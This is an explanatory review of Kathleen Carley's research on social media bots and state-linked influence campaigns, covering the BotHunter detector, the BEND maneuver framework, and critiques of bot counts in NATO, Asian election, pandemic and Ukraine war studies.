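# Kathleen Carley's research on state-linked influence campaigns and election disinformation

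## How Carley's group studied the 2018 NATO exercise

Kathleen M. Carley is a professor of societal computing at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Her research group studies influence campaigns, which are coordinated efforts to change what a group of people believes, discusses or does, mostly using software it built itself. Its subjects have included NATO exercises, elections in Asia and the United States, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's pressure on Taiwan. In nearly all of this work, the group asks whether the accounts were bots (social media accounts run wholly or partly by software), whether a state was behind them, and whether the campaign changed anything.

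The group works through two centers at Carnegie Mellon. Computational Analysis of Social and Organizational Systems (CASOS) develops methods to analyse networks of people and organizations. The Center for Informed Democracy and Social Cybersecurity (IDeaS) studies disinformation, hate speech and extremism online. *Social cybersecurity* (Carley, 2020) defines the field as dealing with people and with how others can use the online environment to change what they talk about and whom they talk to, whereas ordinary cybersecurity protects computers and databases.

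The US Office of Naval Research has funded much of this research. *Interoperable pipelines for social cyber-security* (Uyheng, Magelinski, Villa-Cox and colleagues, 2020), the group's study of Twitter during a NATO exercise, credits four of the office's awards, including one for the bot detector BotHunter. *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026), a thesis that Carley supervised, credits the same BotHunter award, along with the US Army and the Knight Foundation. Carley has been open about the military use, writing in the office's magazine, Future Force (2020), that tools of this kind "support the information dominance goals of the US Navy". The sponsor's stake in the argument is a reason to look for counts by other researchers, though it does not make the group's measurements wrong.

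### The exercise and the finding

Trident Juncture 2018 was NATO's largest exercise since the Cold War. For two weeks, until November 7, about 50,000 personnel from 31 NATO and partner countries trained in Norway against a fictional invader. Uyheng and colleagues found "significant bot activity aiming to discredit NATO", directed at key allied countries.

Carley singles out Germany among the allies. In *Social Cyber-Security Dynamics*, a talk given seven months after the exercise, Carley (2019) presented a diagram of Russian messaging about NATO under the heading "Divide and Conquer". The diagram contrasts two discouraging messages, that Germany would lack the capability and that NATO costs too much, with a reassuring one, that Germany would take part in three exercises. It also shows whether Russia or the allies sent each message and who passed it on. *BEND and Information Maneuvers* (Carley,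 2021), a later set of slides, repeats the diagram and adds "Protests in Germany" as a result. The diagram includes no evidence connecting the protesters with the messages. People protest against NATO for many reasons, so showing an effect would require evidence that the protesters had seen the posts and acted on them.

### How the software works

Uyheng and colleagues argued for a method as much as they reported on NATO. They wanted analysts to pass a single data set through several tools that could use one another's output, which they called an interoperable pipeline. Blane, Bellutta and Carley (2022) ran a similar pipeline on tweets about vaccines and described the steps in detail in *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout*.

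The researchers first choose keywords and download matching tweets through Twitter's interface for programmers. All later analysis depends on these keywords, because an account that attacks NATO without using them never enters the data.

BotHunter then gives every account a bot score from 0 to 1, an estimate of how likely the account is to be a bot. It is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on accounts that people had already labelled. The inputs include the number of followers and friends, the length of the screen name, the age of the account, and the timing and content of its tweets. Many accounts are what the group calls cyborgs, in which a person writes the delicate replies and a program does the high-volume posting.

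Counting bots from their scores requires a cut-off. Blane and colleagues chose 0.75 to mislabel fewer people as bots, accepting that they would miss some bots. David Beskow, an army officer who built BotHunter with Carley, used 0.65 in the article he wrote with her for the naval magazine. They examined 1.6 million tweets from 330,000 accounts that had mentioned, answered or retweeted Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik. They counted 56,000 of the accounts, about 17 percent, as probable bots, a figure that a higher cut-off could only have lowered.

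Carley's group trained the main version of BotHunter on about 20,000 accounts that had attacked NATO and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a unit of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. That should help it detect similar accounts at a NATO exercise, but there is less reason to trust its results for other kinds of accounts. Carley has warned that detectors trained on different data often disagree, and this problem became the subject of a public dispute over the group's election studies.

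Next, the program ORA turns the tweets into networks. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts when one retweets, replies to or mentions the other. Other networks link accounts to the hashtags they use. ORA uses the pattern of lines to identify communities and influential accounts, including "super-spreaders", whose posts reach many others, and "super-friends", who have many two-way exchanges. It can also estimate stance, the side an account takes. The analyst labels a few hashtags as for or against something. The program assigns a stance to accounts that use those hashtags, then to other hashtags used mostly by one side, and repeats these steps across the network.

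A companion program, Netmapper, analyzes the language of messages by counting cues such as positive and negative words, types of pronouns, and emojis. It is meant to measure feeling toward a particular subject rather than the mood of the whole message. For example, a tweet that angrily condemns Russian attacks on the United States is negative in tone but friendly to the United States. Carley reports that the two measures give opposite results as much as half the time.

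The analyst can then look closely at single accounts or small parts of the network. For Trident Juncture, Uyheng and colleagues drew the network of accounts that had interacted with Sputnik and coloured red the ones "conservatively predicted to be bots". Such a picture helps analysts decide where to look next, but it doesn't show who is behind an account or a campaign, which is known as attribution. Some people retweet Sputnik because they agree with it, and others quote it to mock it. An automated account near a Russian outlet in the network might belong to the Russian state, to an enthusiast or to a company selling retweets.

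### The sixteen maneuvers

The group uses a list of maneuvers called BEND to describe what accounts are doing, rather than what kind of accounts they are. In each maneuver, a sender tries to change either the story under discussion or the community discussing it. The definitions below follow Carley's 2020 article and 2021 slides.

| Direction | Changing the story | Changing the community |
|---|---|---|
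| Positive | **Engage**: bring up a related and relevant topic | **Back**: make an opinion leader more important, or create one |
| Positive | **Explain**: give details on the topic | **Build**: create a group, or the appearance of one |
| Positive | **Excite**: cause joy or enthusiasm | **Bridge**: connect two or more groups |
| Positive | **Enhance**: encourage the group to continue with the topic | **Boost**: make a group grow, or seem to grow |
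| Negative | **Dismiss**: argue that the topic is unimportant | **Neutralize**: make an opinion leader less important |
| Negative | **Distort**: alter the main message | **Nuke**: break up a group, or make it seem broken up |
| Negative | **Dismay**: cause worry, sadness or anger | **Narrow**: cut a group off from other groups |
| Negative | **Distract**: switch to an irrelevant topic | **Neglect**: shrink a group, or make it seem smaller |

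Later authors use "negate" instead of "nuke". "Positive" and "negative" describe a direction and carry no moral judgment. In one of Carley's cases, bots that appeared to serve Russia's interests introduced young Ukrainian men to one another by mentioning them together in tweets about pictures of women (build, excite). The bots later sent the new group information about where to get guns.

The four negative story maneuvers are older than BEND. Ben Nimmo, an analyst of Russian propaganda, had described the techniques of that propaganda as dismiss, distort, distract and dismay, and Carley presented this list in her 2019 talk as "traditional information warfare". (Her 2020 article has "disrupt" instead of "dismiss" in the text, but "dismiss" in its table.) She objected to stopping at four because they cover only harmful messages, and leave out encouragement and the work of assembling an audience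 before telling it anything.

DFRLab applied the older list to Trident Juncture while the exercise was still under way. In DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018), distortion is the most prominent tactic. For example, Russia's defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, called the exercise offensive and "near Russia's border", though its core area was at least 1,000 kilometers away. DFRLab used "dismissal" for articles that mocked NATO as too weak to defend its members, including one that compared it to an elephant that cannot fight. It used "dismay" for boasts about a Russian electronic warfare system and "distraction" for the claim that NATO should worry about terrorism instead. The analysts were reading articles from named outlets, many of them Kremlin-funded, so attribution was much less of a problem than it is for researchers who start from anonymous accounts.

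The categories can overlap. Carley's example of "dismay" is a Russian meme suggesting that NATO was weak because women headed many members' defence ministries, but DFRLab classified the theme of NATO's weakness as "dismiss". Both choices are defensible, since ridicule can belittle its target and also worry the target's supporters.

### A frigate, a tanker and three bots

As the exercise was ending, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with an oil tanker in a fjord. In her 2021 slides, Carley identifies three accounts as bots, "each putting a spin on the accident". One mostly retweeted others, and she labels its activity "enhance" and "narrow". She labels the second account's activity "enhance" because it often tweeted about mishaps, and the third's "enhance" and "explain".

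Labels like these come from combining the two kinds of evidence. Hicks (2025) describes the procedure in *AI-Enabled Social Cyber Maneuver Detection and Creation*, another thesis that Carley supervised. Netmapper extracts the language cues from each message. ORA combines them with data on the sender's place in the network, then reports which maneuvers the message fits and whom it addresses. So a tweet full of detail about the collision, sent into a group already discussing it, would suggest "explain" or "enhance." A run of angry words would suggest "dismay," and mentions that connect two separate groups would suggest "bridge."

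An amateur who follows naval news would leave much the same traces as the third bot. In the largest group discussing the frigate, according to Carley's slides, every key participant was human and a verified account did most to steer the conversation. Members were adding information, which Carley labels "enhance", as she does when bots do it. A bot label also doesn't imply hostility. Carley notes that some of the bots in frequent contact with NATO's own accounts wrote in several languages and might simply have been distributing news.

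A detected maneuver cannot prove intent, because the cues record how a message is worded and where it went, but not why someone sent it. Carley's 2020 article lists identifying motives among the field's unsolved problems. In her case of a Syrian charity campaign, bots drew attention to an imam and then sent his followers appeals on behalf of Syrian children. The 2019 talk classes the appeals as dismay because they describe suffering, but an honest charity would write much the same way.

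That case also raises doubt about whether the framework is applied consistently. In the talk, following the imam and directing people to the charity's website both count as "back". In the 2020 article, the first is "boost" and the second is "enhance". If the framework's author can classify the same events differently from one year to the next, a single label from a program deserves some caution. As a precaution, Blane and colleagues labelled tweets by hand in addition to using the software's report. Outsiders have a harder time checking the labels because the original formulas are proprietary, as *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) points out.

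Hicks makes a different criticism, that the definitions in BEND describe effects, such as a group that grows or a leader who loses standing, while the usual software detects attempts. A message can have every feature of "boost" and reach nobody. In her slides, Carley describes a successful campaign as one that can turn a group interested in a topic into an echo chamber, a dense and closed circle, which provides a rough test of success. She also lists nine communities of 4 to 73 accounts from the Trident Juncture data. Eight score zero on ORA's measure of echo chambers, and the ninth scores 0.105. These are illustrations, not a full survey, but on this evidence the exercise produced little of what Carley regards as success.

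### Other counts of the same campaign

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia that advises the alliance, also counted bots, using its own method. It reported in *Robotrolling* (2018) that bots wrote 46 percent of Russian-language tweets about NATO in the Baltic states and Poland between August and October 2018, and 17 percent of English-language ones. These figures support Uyheng and colleagues less strongly than the percentages suggest, because the sample held only 6,800 posts. Since 38 percent of those were in Russian, the Russian-language bots produced roughly 1,200 tweets in three months, or about 13 a day.

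Bot activity was also falling. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2017), the first issue in the series, had put the bots' share of Russian-language messages at 84 percent. The centre then measured about 70 percent for August to October 2017 and 49 percent for May to July 2018. The quarter in which Trident Juncture began had the lowest bot activity the centre had yet seen, and Twitter messaging stayed "subdued" in the run-up to the exercise.

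None of this refutes the Carnegie Mellon study. The centre searched for tweets naming NATO alongside Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland, but the exercise took place in Norway. The centre also stopped counting on October 31, a week before the exercise ended. Its findings closely match Carley's on subject matter. Russian-language messages that quarter were overwhelmingly about mishaps at NATO exercises, and the bots in Carley's study were tweeting about the same thing in November. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2019) went further and reported, from almost three years of data, that inauthentic accounts amplified hostile pro-Kremlin coverage whenever a military exercise took place.

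They differ over how much the bots mattered. In the centre's map of the conversation, bots were near the edge, while RT and Sputnik formed something like a bridge from the Russian-language space into the English one. Most of the accounts that Twitter had removed since May were anonymous people, not bots, and the centre saw manipulation moving steadily toward fake accounts run by hand. Because BotHunter looks for automation, such a shift would make it miss a growing part of any campaign.

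Estimates of the campaign's reach are mixed. DFRLab found that Kremlin-controlled and pro-Kremlin outlets published about 15 percent of online articles on NATO between October 2 and November 2, and concluded that they had failed to dominate the conversation. Hostile content did better on YouTube. Katrin Galeano, Rick Galeano and Nitin Agarwal, writing in the same issue of Future Force as Carley, classed 29 percent of the exercise's content there as hostile and 7 percent as NATO's own. Hostile videos drew more views and comments on average, with strong signs that some of that attention was automated. But many of the channels covering the exercise wanted advertising money and copied free military footage to get it. The most watched subject was the frigate collision, and one channel's video of it drew more than 330,000 views.

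## Bots in Asian elections and the dispute over counting them, 2019 to 2021

After the NATO exercise, Carley's group used BotHunter to study national elections in Asia. In *Computational Analysis of Bot Activity in the Asia-Pacific*, Uyheng and Carley (2021) compared bot activity on Twitter during the 2019 elections in Indonesia and the Philippines and the 2020 elections in Taiwan and Singapore. Most earlier work on election bots dealt with the United States and Western Europe. Uyheng and Carley did not attribute any of the bots to a state or firmly claim that the bots had changed what people thought or felt.

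### Four elections compared

The researchers collected tweets that used official election hashtags, such as #Halalan2019 in the Philippines, or named leading candidates. Singapore's parliament dissolved only about a month before the vote, so the researchers limited every data set to five weeks, ending a week after election day. Indonesia and the Philippines produced far more tweets (866,000 and 779,000) than Taiwan and Singapore (274,000 and 240,000).

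Accounts with higher bot scores posted more. In Indonesia, accounts scoring above 0.9 wrote about four times as many tweets as those scoring below 0.1. In the Philippines and Singapore, they wrote twice as many. In Taiwan, they wrote only about 50 percent more, and the number of tweets rose unevenly with bot score.

Uyheng and Carley used a measure called assortativity to see whom the bots interacted with. It is positive when accounts mostly interact with others that have similar bot scores, zero when the scores make no difference, and negative when high scorers tend to interact with low scorers. Replies had one of the two highest values in every country, reaching 0.54 in Singapore, and Uyheng and Carley took this to mean that bots and people cannot sustain a conversation. Because the values for mentions were negative in Indonesia, Singapore and Taiwan, they concluded that bots there used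 mentions to reach people. But those values were only -0.01 and -0.02, about what one would expect if bot scores made no difference to whom accounts mentioned.

ORA then divided each network into communities. In Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, bot scores were high both in dense communities whose members rarely talked to outsiders and in loose communities whose members often did. Uyheng and Carley suggest that some bots join the main conversation while others stay in closed circles on its fringe. However, a group of three or four accounts needs very few links to be dense, so some of these circles may be tiny. In Taiwan, denser communities had lower bot scores.

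Accounts that used simple language generally had higher bot scores, but the link between abusive language and bot scores varied by country. In Indonesia, abusive language was associated with higher bot scores, especially in accounts that also used more complex language. In Taiwan, it was more typical of people. The authors found no difference in the Philippines or Singapore, although their summary table lists abusive language as a bot trait in both countries.

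Bots and people mostly shared the same hashtags and websites, but bots favoured blogs and partisan material, including a Philippine hashtag alleging that the 2016 vice-presidential election was stolen. They also favoured many topics unrelated to voting, such as Korean pop groups and, in Singapore, jewellery for sale. Bots used a QAnon slogan in the Philippines and Singapore, but the authors call its use minor.

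The Indonesian list has many hashtags supporting President Joko Widodo and several that name local police forces or their public relations offices. Those are the clearest signs of a government in the lists, and they look like ordinary publicity. As with the accounts around Sputnik, the hashtags an account shares don't show who runs it.

### How the cut-off changes the count

Uyheng and Carley counted bots at five cut-offs. The table shows three of them, with the number of accounts at each calculated from the rounded percentages.

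| Election | Accounts | Bots at 0.5 | Bots at 0.8 | Bots at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 204,000 | 106,000 (52%) | 22,400 (11%) | 6,100 (3%) |
| Philippines | 227,000 | 118,000 (52%) | 25,000 (11%) | 4,500 (2%) |
| Taiwan | 86,000 | 54,200 (63%) | 21,500 (25%) | 8,600 (10%) |
| Singapore | 42,000 | 29,800 (71%) | 11,300 (27%) | 4,200 (10%) |

In Singapore, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 reclassifies about 25,600 accounts from bots to humans. The researchers prefer 0.8, which they call conservative and had used before.

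The choice also affects comparisons between countries. Uyheng and Carley write that the raw numbers of bots were much higher in Indonesia and the Philippines. That is true at 0.5, but at 0.8 Taiwan has almost as many bots as Indonesia, and at 0.9 it has the most of all four.

A badly placed cut-off makes a headline percentage unreliable, but a trend within one conversation can still hold. *Brexit and bots*, a study of Twitter during the 2019 British election, reports that bot activity rose steeply shortly before the vote, whichever cut-off the researchers chose.

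### Do the scores measure automation?

Nobody had a list of the real bots in these elections, so Uyheng and Carley checked BotHunter indirectly. They first compared its scores with those from Botometer, a rival detector from Indiana University, using 1,000 accounts per country, 100 from each tenth of the BotHunter scale. The two sets of scores were positively but weakly correlated in all four countries (r = 0.13 to 0.27), so one detector's scores account for only about 2 to 7 percent of the variation in the other's.

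Part of the mismatch may come from timing. The researchers collected the Botometer scores more than a year after the BotHunter ones, and by then they could not score accounts that Twitter had suspended. They also suggested that BotHunter might mislabel fewer people as bots because it tended to give lower scores than Botometer, but the lower scores could equally mean that it misses more bots.

The second check compared the scores with Twitter's later suspensions. In Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, Twitter had suspended a larger share of the accounts in the higher score bands (r = 0.52 to 0.77). The p-values ran from .006 to .12, so not all three correlations were statistically significant. In Taiwan there was no sign of a link (r = -0.15, p = .67). These correlations compare bands of scores, about ten per country, rather than individual accounts. They are also an imperfect test of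 automation, because Twitter permitted many automated accounts and suspended people as well as bots for breaking its rules.

Uyheng and Carley cite two critiques of supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples. One is Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's 2020 paper, *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*. A false positive is a person whom the detector labels a bot, and even a fairly good detector can produce many. For example, if 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 80 percent of the bots but also flags 10 percent of the people will flag 80 bots and 90 people.

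The other critique, from Stefano Cresci of the Italian National Research Council, who reviewed ten years of bot detection in 2020, is that bots change, so a detector trained on old ones may not recognise new ones. First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* recounts that bot makers changed their tactics once the first detectors appeared and platforms tightened their rules. A research review from the Social Science Research Council describes evidence from US elections that bots behaved quite differently from people in 2016 but had very similar patterns of activity by 2018.

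Uyheng and Carley concede much of this, accepting that a fixed tool cannot fully keep up with bots that change. But they argue that scoring individual accounts is still a useful first step and that knowledge of familiar bots can help uncover unfamiliar behaviour. They used the simplest version of BotHunter, which relies mainly on account details, so that their findings about the bots' language and networks would not just repeat the features the detector had used to identify them. For most of the analysis, they used the whole range of scores instead of sorting accounts into bots and people.

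Using the whole range of scores removes the arbitrary cut-off, but it doesn't help if the scores measure the wrong thing. If BotHunter gave high scores to people who used Twitter in unusual ways, every trend in the study would partly describe those people. The analysis of hashtags and links also used cut-offs, comparing accounts that scored above 0.8 with accounts that scored below 0.2.

### The "reopening America" claims

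The same problem had already caused a public argument. In May 2020, between the Taiwanese and Singaporean elections, Carnegie Mellon publicised early results from more than 200 million tweets about the coronavirus. *Researchers* (2020), an NPR story by Bobby Allyn on Michigan Public, reported that nearly half of the accounts spreading messages about the pandemic were likely bots. Fox Business' *Twitter bots propel coronavirus reopening discussion* reported that nearly half of the users discussing the end of lockdowns "could be bots". HuffPost gave a figure for tweets instead of accounts, 45 to 65 percent. These claims are not interchangeable, because a small number of very active accounts can write a large share of tweets.

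Carnegie Mellon University's *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots* reports that 82 percent of the 50 most influential retweeters were bots, as were 62 percent of the top 1,000. It attributes 34 percent of tweets about "reopening America" to definite bots and 66 percent to accounts that were possibly people with software helping them. Those shares add up to 100 percent, which, taken literally, leaves no tweets from people posting without software help.

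Carley had worded the claim more carefully in a seminar on March 31. *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020), a blog post that collected reactions to the claims, quotes the seminar's estimate that about 45 percent of users were "more than 50% likely to be bots", which is a cut-off of 0.5. At the same cut-off, the shares in all four Asian elections were higher, from 52 to 71 percent.

The choice of cut-off matters because Carley told reporters that the pandemic was attracting up to twice as much bot activity as the group had predicted from earlier disasters, crises and elections. According to the journalist Karen Hao, quoted in the same post, Carley put the normal level at 10 to 20 percent. Bot levels in the Indonesian and Philippine elections fall in that range only at a cut-off of about 0.8. If the normal level came from a strict cut-off and the pandemic figure from a loose one,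 some or all of the apparent surge came from the change in cut-off.

In June, Bloomberg's *We can't blame the bots* (2020) reported a further problem with the 62 percent figure. Carley told Bloomberg that it covered only "bots retweeting tweets posted by state-sponsored media accounts" about the pandemic. About a dozen news outlets had published the broader claim, and Hillary Clinton's tweet of it had drawn more than 50,000 interactions. The university revised its press release but still did not mention the state-sponsored media.

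Carley said the bot activity looked like "a propaganda machine" and "definitely matches the Russian and Chinese playbooks", but that proving it would take enormous resources. The university said the team could not point to specific entities behind the bots. Carley also offered explanations that did not involve a foreign state, including people at home with time to build bots and groups that hired firms to run them.

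A match with a playbook is weak evidence for attribution because others can copy the methods. For the 62 percent figure, the resemblance was partly built in, because accounts that retweet state media repeat what state media say.

### What the critics answered

Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, saw "little evidence that the dramatic conclusions" were accurate and complained that bot studies often dismissed real activity as inauthentic. The blogger who quoted Roth raised a more basic objection, having found no paper, data, method or code to check. Carley told Bloomberg that the team had many findings that were not in the press release, which may well have been true, but her answer gave outsiders nothing to test.

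In *Bot or not* (2020), Twitter argued that detectors such as Botometer rely on misleading public details. Twitter itself assigned usernames ending in strings of digits, a dissident may have good reason to post no photograph, and someone who tweets 100 times about the Super Bowl may be a football fan. Twitter's view carries some weight because the company could see signals that outside researchers could not, but it also had a commercial interest in low bot counts.

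Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher, examined accounts one by one. In a series of posts, Kazemi (2020) presented a different study as a model, a paper on pandemic bots by Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California. Ferrara had published the keywords and data and excluded accounts with middling scores. But when Kazemi checked the accounts that Botometer rated most bot-like, he found nearly all the problems at the top of the scale. Every account he had found above 0.9 seemed to belong to an older person using Twitter awkwardly, often by automatically copying posts from Facebook.

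Kazemi then began auditing the accounts used to train Botometer. About 5 percent of the "bots" he had checked were people playing the same mobile game, which posted to Twitter on their behalf. English-speaking students had also labelled people as bots for writing in other languages, in a creole, or in an unfamiliar style of English. The audit was unfinished, was done by one person, and covered Botometer, not BotHunter. Kazemi's only evidence about the accounts that the Carnegie Mellon group had labelled as bots was an informal check of a few accounts from April, some of which belonged to people who posted videos of themselves.

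Even so, his findings cast doubt on parts of the Asian study. Kazemi reported that Botometer had a problem with Korean pop fans, and Korean pop was among the subjects that Uyheng and Carley linked to bots in all four countries. They also linked bots to IFTTT, a service that copies material from one site to another, which is what Kazemi's Facebook users were doing. Accounts that use IFTTT are at least partly automated, but they are little evidence that anyone was trying to sway an election.

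### Where detection stands now

Ng and Carley (2025) tried to settle what "bot" means in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, published in Scientific Reports. They define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and breaks relationships. They deliberately left malice out of the definition because the same technology can spread lies or post public health updates. Twitter had taken much the same position in 2020. On this definition, many of Kazemi's awkward users are bots, or at least cyborgs, while a paid propagandist who types every message is not. Some of the disputed labels are therefore correct, but a bot count becomes a less reliable measure of manipulation.

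Ng and Carley ran BotHunter on about 200 million users and 5 billion tweets from seven data sets, including ones on the Asian elections, the coronavirus, the reopening debate and two superhero films. Bots made up about 20 percent of users on average, with a peak of 43 percent in the 2020 US elections. The bot share in both pandemic data sets was therefore lower than the 45 percent or more reported publicly in May 2020.

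The study also found that bots consistently used more hashtags and positive words, while people replied more within conversations, which fits the earlier result on replies in Asia. Because BotHunter classified the accounts, these are differences between accounts with high and low bot scores, and any errors in the scores affect the comparison.

Ng and Carley propose a baseline of 20 percent bots, above which an analyst should watch for manipulation. The baseline is only useful if analysts use the same detector and cut-off. All four Asian elections are far above it at a cut-off of 0.5 and below it at 0.9. Ng and Carley add that their estimate agrees with Elon Musk's claim that at least 20 percent of Twitter users were bots. But Musk was disputing the company's own figure of under 5 percent during his takeover, so his claim is hardly independent support. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on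 Twitter?* (2022), Botometer's creators wrote that the argument over a percentage missed the point, because many accounts mix the behaviour of bots and people.

People are no better than software at spotting bots. Ng and Carley cite research in which security students did about as well as random guessing. They list detection as an open problem because bots keep evolving. They also list telling harmful bots from useful ones and curbing the harmful ones without disrupting human conversation.

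## Russian and Chinese campaigns over Ukraine and Taiwan, 2022 to 2024

*Characterization and Comparison of Russian and Chinese Disinformation Campaigns* (Beskow and Carley, 2020) compares 3,667 accounts from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St. Petersburg company that runs social media campaigns for the Russian government, with 890 accounts tied to Chinese messaging about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Twitter had already linked the accounts to the two states, suspended them and published their tweets, so Beskow and Carley knew who ran them, unlike the accounts in the group's studies of the Asian elections. The Russian operators spent years posing as members of American subcultures and made memes to suit each one. The Chinese operators seem to have bought old accounts with unrelated histories and used them to spam a single message, an approach that Beskow and Carley call "reactionary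 and ad hoc". They add that the tasks differed greatly, since Russia was interfering in a distant election and China was trying to control the story of events inside its own borders.

Twitter based its case against the Chinese accounts on their internet addresses, which were in mainland China even though the government blocks Twitter there. Outside researchers usually cannot see such addresses, and bot scores would have been a poor substitute because BotHunter labelled only about 9 to 16 percent of the IRA accounts and the accounts around them as bots. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Carley's group was again working without a list of covert state accounts.

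### The first weeks of the war in Ukraine

*Multiplatform Social Cybersecurity Analysis of the Information Environment* (Kloo, Marigliano and Carley, 2024) compares Twitter with Telegram, a messaging service popular in both Russia and Ukraine. The US Army funded the researchers' work, and they present it as a demonstration of ORA, not a full account of the information war. Their Twitter data contain 640,681 tweets from February 8 to March 15, 2022, that mention Russia or Ukraine. To make the data manageable, they kept only bots and the users those bots had interacted with.

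Telegram offered researchers no keyword search, so Kloo and colleagues started with the Telegram channels linked in the tweets and added other channels that those channels mentioned. They collected 246,272 messages from 1,254 channels, all from March 1. They acknowledge that this method can miss relevant channels but say they know of no better one.

The researchers looked for bots with BotBuster, the newer of their group's two detectors, which combines several models that examine an account's text and connections. They then used ORA to sort accounts and channels by stance. Almost all Ukrainian-language Telegram channels were anti-Russian, and nearly all Russian-language channels were pro-Russian. English-language channels were more divided but leaned toward Russia.

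On Twitter, pro-Ukrainian bots outnumbered pro-Russian ones but interacted mostly with accounts on their own side, while pro-Russian bots interacted more with neutral accounts. Pro-Ukrainian bots concentrated on building their own community, and pro-Russian bots on negative maneuvers. On Telegram, "neglect" (shrinking a group) was by far the most common maneuver, because users on both sides regularly posted insults about the other side's identity. Pro-Russian bots on Telegram posted twice as many hashtags and links as pro-Ukrainian bots or human users.

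### Was the Russian operation more sophisticated?

Kloo and colleagues conclude that Russia ran the more sophisticated operation. Their best evidence is the pro-Russian bots' contact with neutral accounts, since a campaign that reaches undecided people is more likely to persuade someone. But the same pattern could arise without a strategy. They report that Twitter was much more pro-Ukrainian by volume, so a pro-Ukrainian bot that contacted accounts at random would mostly reach its own side, while a pro-Russian bot doing the same would find few allies. Ruling this out would require comparing the bots' contacts with the mix of accounts available to them. Kloo and colleagues don't report that mix for Twitter, and they illustrate the difference with one prominent bot from each side.

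The hashtags support the opposite conclusion. Anti-Russian hashtags formed a denser network, which the authors describe as showing more apparent coordination. They suggest that pro-Russian bots did not prioritise hashtags, but those bots may just have been less organised.

The argument about Telegram rests partly on about 30 of 66,555 users, observed on a single day. Only pro-Russian users who were not bots used "neutralize" and "back", the two maneuvers aimed at opinion leaders. They could be following a plan, or they could be a few partisans arguing about well-known commentators. The paper also names the maneuvers inconsistently. Its discussion section calls the pair "build" and "neutralize", and it classes both as narrative maneuvers, although BEND lists them under changing the community.

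Kloo and colleagues also report that 667 Telegram users, or 2.5 percent, were bots, but 667 is 1.0 percent of their stated total. The 2.5 percent figure would fit a total of about 26,700 users, so they may have used a different total without saying so. They describe the Twitter data inconsistently, in one place as bots plus their contacts and in another as bots only. If the second description is right, the neutral accounts that pro-Russian bots reached were also bots, not people who could be persuaded.

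More importantly, Kloo and colleagues labeled the bots "pro-Russian" based on their stance and offer no evidence that the Russian state ran or paid for any of them.

Marigliano, Ng and Carley also treat pro-Russian bots as part of a Russian state campaign in their 2024 study of Twitter. The study covers the invasion, a midpoint in the 2022 fighting and Ukraine's counteroffensive at Kherson. They grouped tweets by topic, identified BEND maneuvers, and used Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, to sort moral appeals into types such as care and loyalty. Pro-Russian bots presented the invasion as necessary and protective while disparaging NATO and Ukraine. Pro-Ukrainian accounts countered with appeals to global solidarity and democracy. The pro-Russian message matches Moscow's official justification for the war, but sympathisers could repeat it without state direction.

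### Other counts of the war on Twitter

In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2023) studied accounts that used hashtags such as #IStandWithPutin between February and July 2022. They removed news reports and tweets that used the hashtags to attack Russia, which left 349,455 messages. These drew about 251,000 retweets and reached some 14.4 million users. The researchers classed 20.28 percent of the accounts spreading the messages as bots, using a Botometer cut-off of 0.5. Bots were especially active in India, South Africa and Pakistan, all of which had abstained when the United Nations voted to deplore the invasion. A comparable search for pro-Ukrainian hashtags returned 9.8 million messages, 28 times as many.

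Geissler and colleagues infer a large-scale Russian propaganda campaign, but their bot labels are questionable. Botometer returned scores for only 62.5 percent of users. Twitter had already acted against some of the others, so the missing accounts may include the most obvious bots. As a check, the researchers ran a second program, Bot Sentinel, on 2,661 accounts. The two programs produced similar bot shares, about 25 and 27 percent, which the researchers take as support for their estimate. But the programs gave the same label to only 61.93 percent of the accounts, and random labeling in those proportions would produce about 61.6 percent agreement. The researchers explain that Bot Sentinel looks for a broader class of misbehaving accounts. This is reasonable, but it also makes Bot Sentinel a weak check on Botometer.

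Even if the 20.28 percent figure is accurate, it is not alarming, because it is nearly the same as Ng and Carley's later baseline, though they used BotHunter.

Smart, Watt and colleagues at the University of Adelaide collected 5.2 million tweets from the first fortnight of the war for *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022). They found that 90.16 percent of accounts mostly used pro-Ukrainian hashtags and 6.80 percent mostly used pro-Russian ones. They counted an account as a bot if any of several Botometer scores exceeded 0.43. By that rule, 54 percent of the accounts they could score were bots. The rule is looser than Geissler's, which probably explains much of the difference between their figures. The two sides looked equally automated, with average scores of 0.42 for pro-Russian accounts and 0.43 for pro-Ukrainian ones.

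Smart and colleagues also tried to measure influence by estimating how much one group's earlier posts helped to predict the wording of another group's later posts. By this measure, pro-Ukrainian bots had a significant influence on pro-Ukrainian humans, which fits Kloo's finding that those bots addressed their own side. But the most influential group overall was pro-Russian accounts that were not bots. In a separate test, the level of bot activity and the mood of human posts each helped to predict the other. The researchers accept that outside factors may be involved. News from the front, for example, could affect bots and people at the same time.

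The Adelaide team describes a surge of pro-Russian bots on March 2 as "likely used by Russian authorities". Its evidence is mostly that the surge came on the day Russia captured the city of Kherson. Twitter removed more than 100 accounts that had pushed #IStandWithPutin for breaking its rules on manipulation and spam, but those rules apply to all accounts, whether or not they are linked to a state.

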